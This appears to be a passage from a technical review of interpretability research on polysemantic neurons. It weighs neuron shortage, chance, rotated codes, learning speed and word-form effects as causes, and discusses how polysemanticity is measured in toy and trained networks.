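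Co-occurrence is more useful for ruling out other explanations than for telling a shortage of neurons from chance. Under a shortage, features that rarely occur together tend to share a neuron, because such pairs cause few errors. Chance initially pairs features regardless of co-occurrence, but those that often occur together may separate later in training, which leaves the same kind of pairs. If the features on a neuron often occur together, neither explanation fits well, and the neuron may instead respond to their combination, like the joint latents of Mencattini and colleagues. Their analysis also shows that even a narrow sparse autoencoder can merge features that occur together or split one feature over several latents, so a list of its latents may not be an accurate list of the network's features. Earlier work had linked splitting to wide autoencoders.

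According to the two-feature calculation above, removing an L1 penalty late in training should destabilise a chance pair, though the spare neuron's weights first need a small push away from zero. The new weight then grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, whereas the features originally formed at a rate proportional to $p$. Features present one time in a hundred would therefore take roughly a hundred times as long to separate as they took to form. Features that never occur together won't separate.

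The results of removing other influences can be even harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues gradually removed noise, their single-layer networks stayed sparse, so the effect of noise can remain after the noise is gone. Removing weight decay might increase the sharing of neurons, because features that the penalty had suppressed could return and take up neurons.

### Splitting a shared neuron

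*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an intervention that could also serve as a test. The intervention would duplicate a neuron that represents two features and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal as before. It would then add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continue gradient descent for a few steps. Lecomte and colleagues hoped that each copy would end up with one of the features, but they had not tried this when they proposed it.

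Their own toy model suggests how well it might work. The following calculation is original to this text, and no simulation has tested it. Because the model uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, splitting a neuron without changing the output gives the encodings

$$W_i = (0.71, 0.71), \qquad W_j = (-0.71, -0.71)$$

on the two copies. The noise makes one copy slightly stronger for each feature, and the L1 penalty then concentrates the feature on that copy. If the noise is independent for the two features, they settle on different copies half the time. One round would therefore separate about half of the pairs, and a second round would separate about half of the rest. Occasional co-occurrence would improve these odds. Without either co-occurrence or the penalty, no force in this model would drive the copies apart.

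But a successful split doesn't show that the sharing was incidental. Duplicating a neuron widens the layer, so two features that shared a neuron because of a shortage could also separate. Writing the copy over an idle neuron would keep the width constant. If the features then separate and no others merge, the layer already had room for both. This control isn't available in a layer without idle neurons, where a shortage is most plausible.

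Lecomte and colleagues also ask whether the final network is enough to tell incidental from necessary polysemanticity, or whether one has to know what happened during training. In the toy model, the final weights show any spare room, and the starting weights show whether both features had the same best neuron from the beginning. Real networks lack a reliable list of features, which undermines nearly every test. Shi and colleagues point out that finding more recoverable features than dimensions would establish superposition, but not which pressure during training caused it. To show that a layer has no more recoverable features than dimensions, one would have to rule out every permitted way of decoding more.

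A convincing study could therefore train networks at different widths and with different seeds, each with and without the penalty or noise, and track the same features in all of them. If sharing fell steadily as width increased, features were paired differently from seed to seed, and the pairs separated when the penalty was removed, it would be hard to defend a shortage of neurons as the explanation.

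### Explanations that involve neither shortage nor chance

A researcher using these tests can also mistake a different cause for one of the two in the table. A rotated code gives polysemantic neurons without any overlap between features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom to choose coordinates. In its examples from ResNet50, an image classifier, one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The paper accepts that nonlinear activation functions encourage features to line up with neurons to some extent. Its examples illustrate how hard it is to identify the cause, since the neurons come from a layer that follows a ReLU, where rotation is not free. To exclude a rotated code, a researcher has to measure the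 angles between the features' directions, because counting what each neuron responds to isn't enough.

Related features may also overlap because their arrangement represents how they are related. Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference and distinguish it from incidental interference, in which unrelated features reuse the same dimensions. For instance, a network may represent the days of the week in a common subspace because their order matters. A neuron in that subspace can respond to several days even if the network has enough neurons and the overlap did not arise by chance. Ivanov and colleagues also use "incidental" more broadly than Lecomte, to include features that share dimensions because this is efficient, whereas the sharing in Lecomte's model doesn't benefit the network.

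Learning speed is another possible cause. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network to report an item's properties in one of three contexts. Every item appeared in every context, but some properties applied in all three and others in only one. The researchers gave the hidden layer more neurons than the task required, used no regularisation, and did nothing to encourage neurons to specialise in one context.

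No neuron was specific to just one of the three contexts. One group of neurons was active on every input, and three other groups were each active in two of the three contexts. Each of these three groups also contributed to properties that didn't apply in the current context, and the other groups cancelled these errors.

To explain this, Jarvis and colleagues built an equivalent network from linear parts that switch on and off depending on the input. A linear part learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated across the examples that switch it on, as measured by the largest singular value of the correlation matrix. Removing inputs or outputs cannot increase this value, so parts that cover more of the task learn first and leave less error for specialised parts to correct.

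The researchers prove that the arrangement they found is the fastest a network with one hidden ReLU layer can use on this task, and the only one that reproduces its loss curve. In the last step of the proof, they compare the two remaining candidates by simulation. The mixing increased with four or five contexts, because each context-dependent group was active in all contexts but one. The mixing persisted with a second hidden layer, although the timing of learning then varied over 100 runs.

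This kind of sharing can occur without a shortage of neurons, a penalty or noise, so a study could easily mistake it for incidental polysemanticity. Widening the layer shouldn't remove it. The seed test is more useful, because the task determines which contexts go together, so the same pattern should reappear in every run. The result is also narrower than a general theory of polysemantic neurons, because these neurons reuse structure that the contexts share, unlike a neuron that responds to dogs and airplanes. Jarvis and colleagues say their method gives insight only when a few groups can reproduce the network, and they leave the connection to polysemanticity for future work.

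### One word with two meanings

In a language model, a neuron that activates on a sentence about a lender and a sentence about a riverside may seem to represent two unrelated features. If both sentences use the word "bank", the neuron may be responding only to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much such cases affect measurements of polysemanticity.

They took 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings from SemCor, a collection of texts with hand-labelled word meanings. They paired sentences in all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, they compared the activations of feedforward neurons at the word in question, using nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

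The same word with different meanings gave more similar activations than different words with the same meaning, in all nine models. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the effect as

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}},$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity for pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so shared words had less influence in later layers.

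Ait Hou and Hwa also applied a standard polysemanticity score to GPT-2. They looked at inputs with ambiguous words and found that about 57 per cent of the pairs that activated high-scoring neurons shared a word. Because the figure covers only these inputs, it doesn't mean that 57 per cent of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. When they corrected the score for shared words, 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one layer were no longer labelled polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4 per cent, so about nine in ten flagged neurons kept the label. They call this reduction a conservative lower bound because the correction considered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

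The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents that were active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its two meanings. In GPT-2, the proportions were similar for an autoencoder with four times as many latents. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such latents represent the form of a word.

One of their own examples makes this conclusion doubtful. They describe a latent that fails to distinguish the meanings of 232 different words and activates on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for one word. Responding to the word form is only one of many reasons a latent may fail to distinguish two meanings. Even so, before counting a neuron in a language model as polysemantic, a researcher should check whether its examples contain the same word.

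### Measurements in networks trained on real tasks

Researchers can measure how polysemantic a trained neuron is in several ways. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents the examples that activate a neuron as vectors, sorts them into two clusters, and adds up the vectors in each. The neuron scores high if the two sums point in different directions. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) used its own index to compare two stages of an image network. It found markedly more polysemantic neurons in the later stage, which it attributes to efficient packing of complex concepts. But this comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since the two stages may also differ in their features, widths and training dynamics.

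How common polysemantic neurons appear to be depends heavily on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class of text in a dataset. The selections for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. The two kinds of review have a lot in common, though, and a neuron that responds to writing about films would count as polysemantic. *Signal in the Noise* counted a neuron as polysemantic only if it was strongly connected to several groups of similar sparse autoencoder features. Fewer than 5 per cent of neurons in each layer of GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M met this stricter criterion.

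Human judgement of a neuron's strongest examples is also an unreliable standard. In the experiment by Bolukbasi and others mentioned at the start, annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

Following neurons through training should help, because incidental polysemanticity is a claim about how neurons came to respond to unrelated features. *TopK Language Models* (2025) examines models in which only the most active units in a layer can pass on a signal. It measured how widely each unit's activations were spread over different words and meanings at successive points in training. The lowest values fell over time, so the most specialised units became more specialised. One unit came to respond selectively to "work" in nearly all layers. However, the lowest values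 are weak evidence of how a typical unit changes. The limit on active units also resembles the activity constraints discussed above, so ordinary models may develop differently.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour settled while the neurons responsible for it kept changing. In Lecomte's toy model, a feature that has settled on a neuron stays there. If drift is common, the largest starting weights may not predict which neurons features end up on in large networks. Features could still share neurons by chance, but the number of shared neurons would also depend on the drift.

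None of these measurements separates polysemantic neurons by cause. Shi and colleagues noted this gap in September 2026, and no later work appears to have filled it. Shi's group considers the question of whether polysemanticity comes from limited capacity or incidental causes partly answered, because each cause operates in its own toy setting. They also write that Lecomte's group observed the incidental effect in trained models, but the trained networks in *Incidental polysemanticity* are toy autoencoders. Observing the effect in some networks also wouldn't show how common it is in others.

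Lecomte and colleagues end their workshop paper by calling for research on how much performance a network loses when it becomes less polysemantic. Such research would measure how much polysemanticity is avoidable, but not how much comes from chance collisions, because avoidable polysemanticity could also come from learning speed or a rotated code.

Two kinds of trained network look promising for a direct test. The first kind plays board games, where the rules define the state of the board and so provide a partial list of relevant features. The second kind forecasts time series. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on one such network, whose author gave a sparse autoencoder more latents to describe one layer. This changed forecasting performance by only 0.214 per cent on average, and many latents stayed inactive. The author concludes that the network doesn't need superposition to forecast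 well, though the result covers only one layer of one model. If neurons in that layer turned out to be polysemantic, a shortage of neurons would be an unlikely explanation, and researchers could test the remaining causes by retraining with different seeds and penalties.
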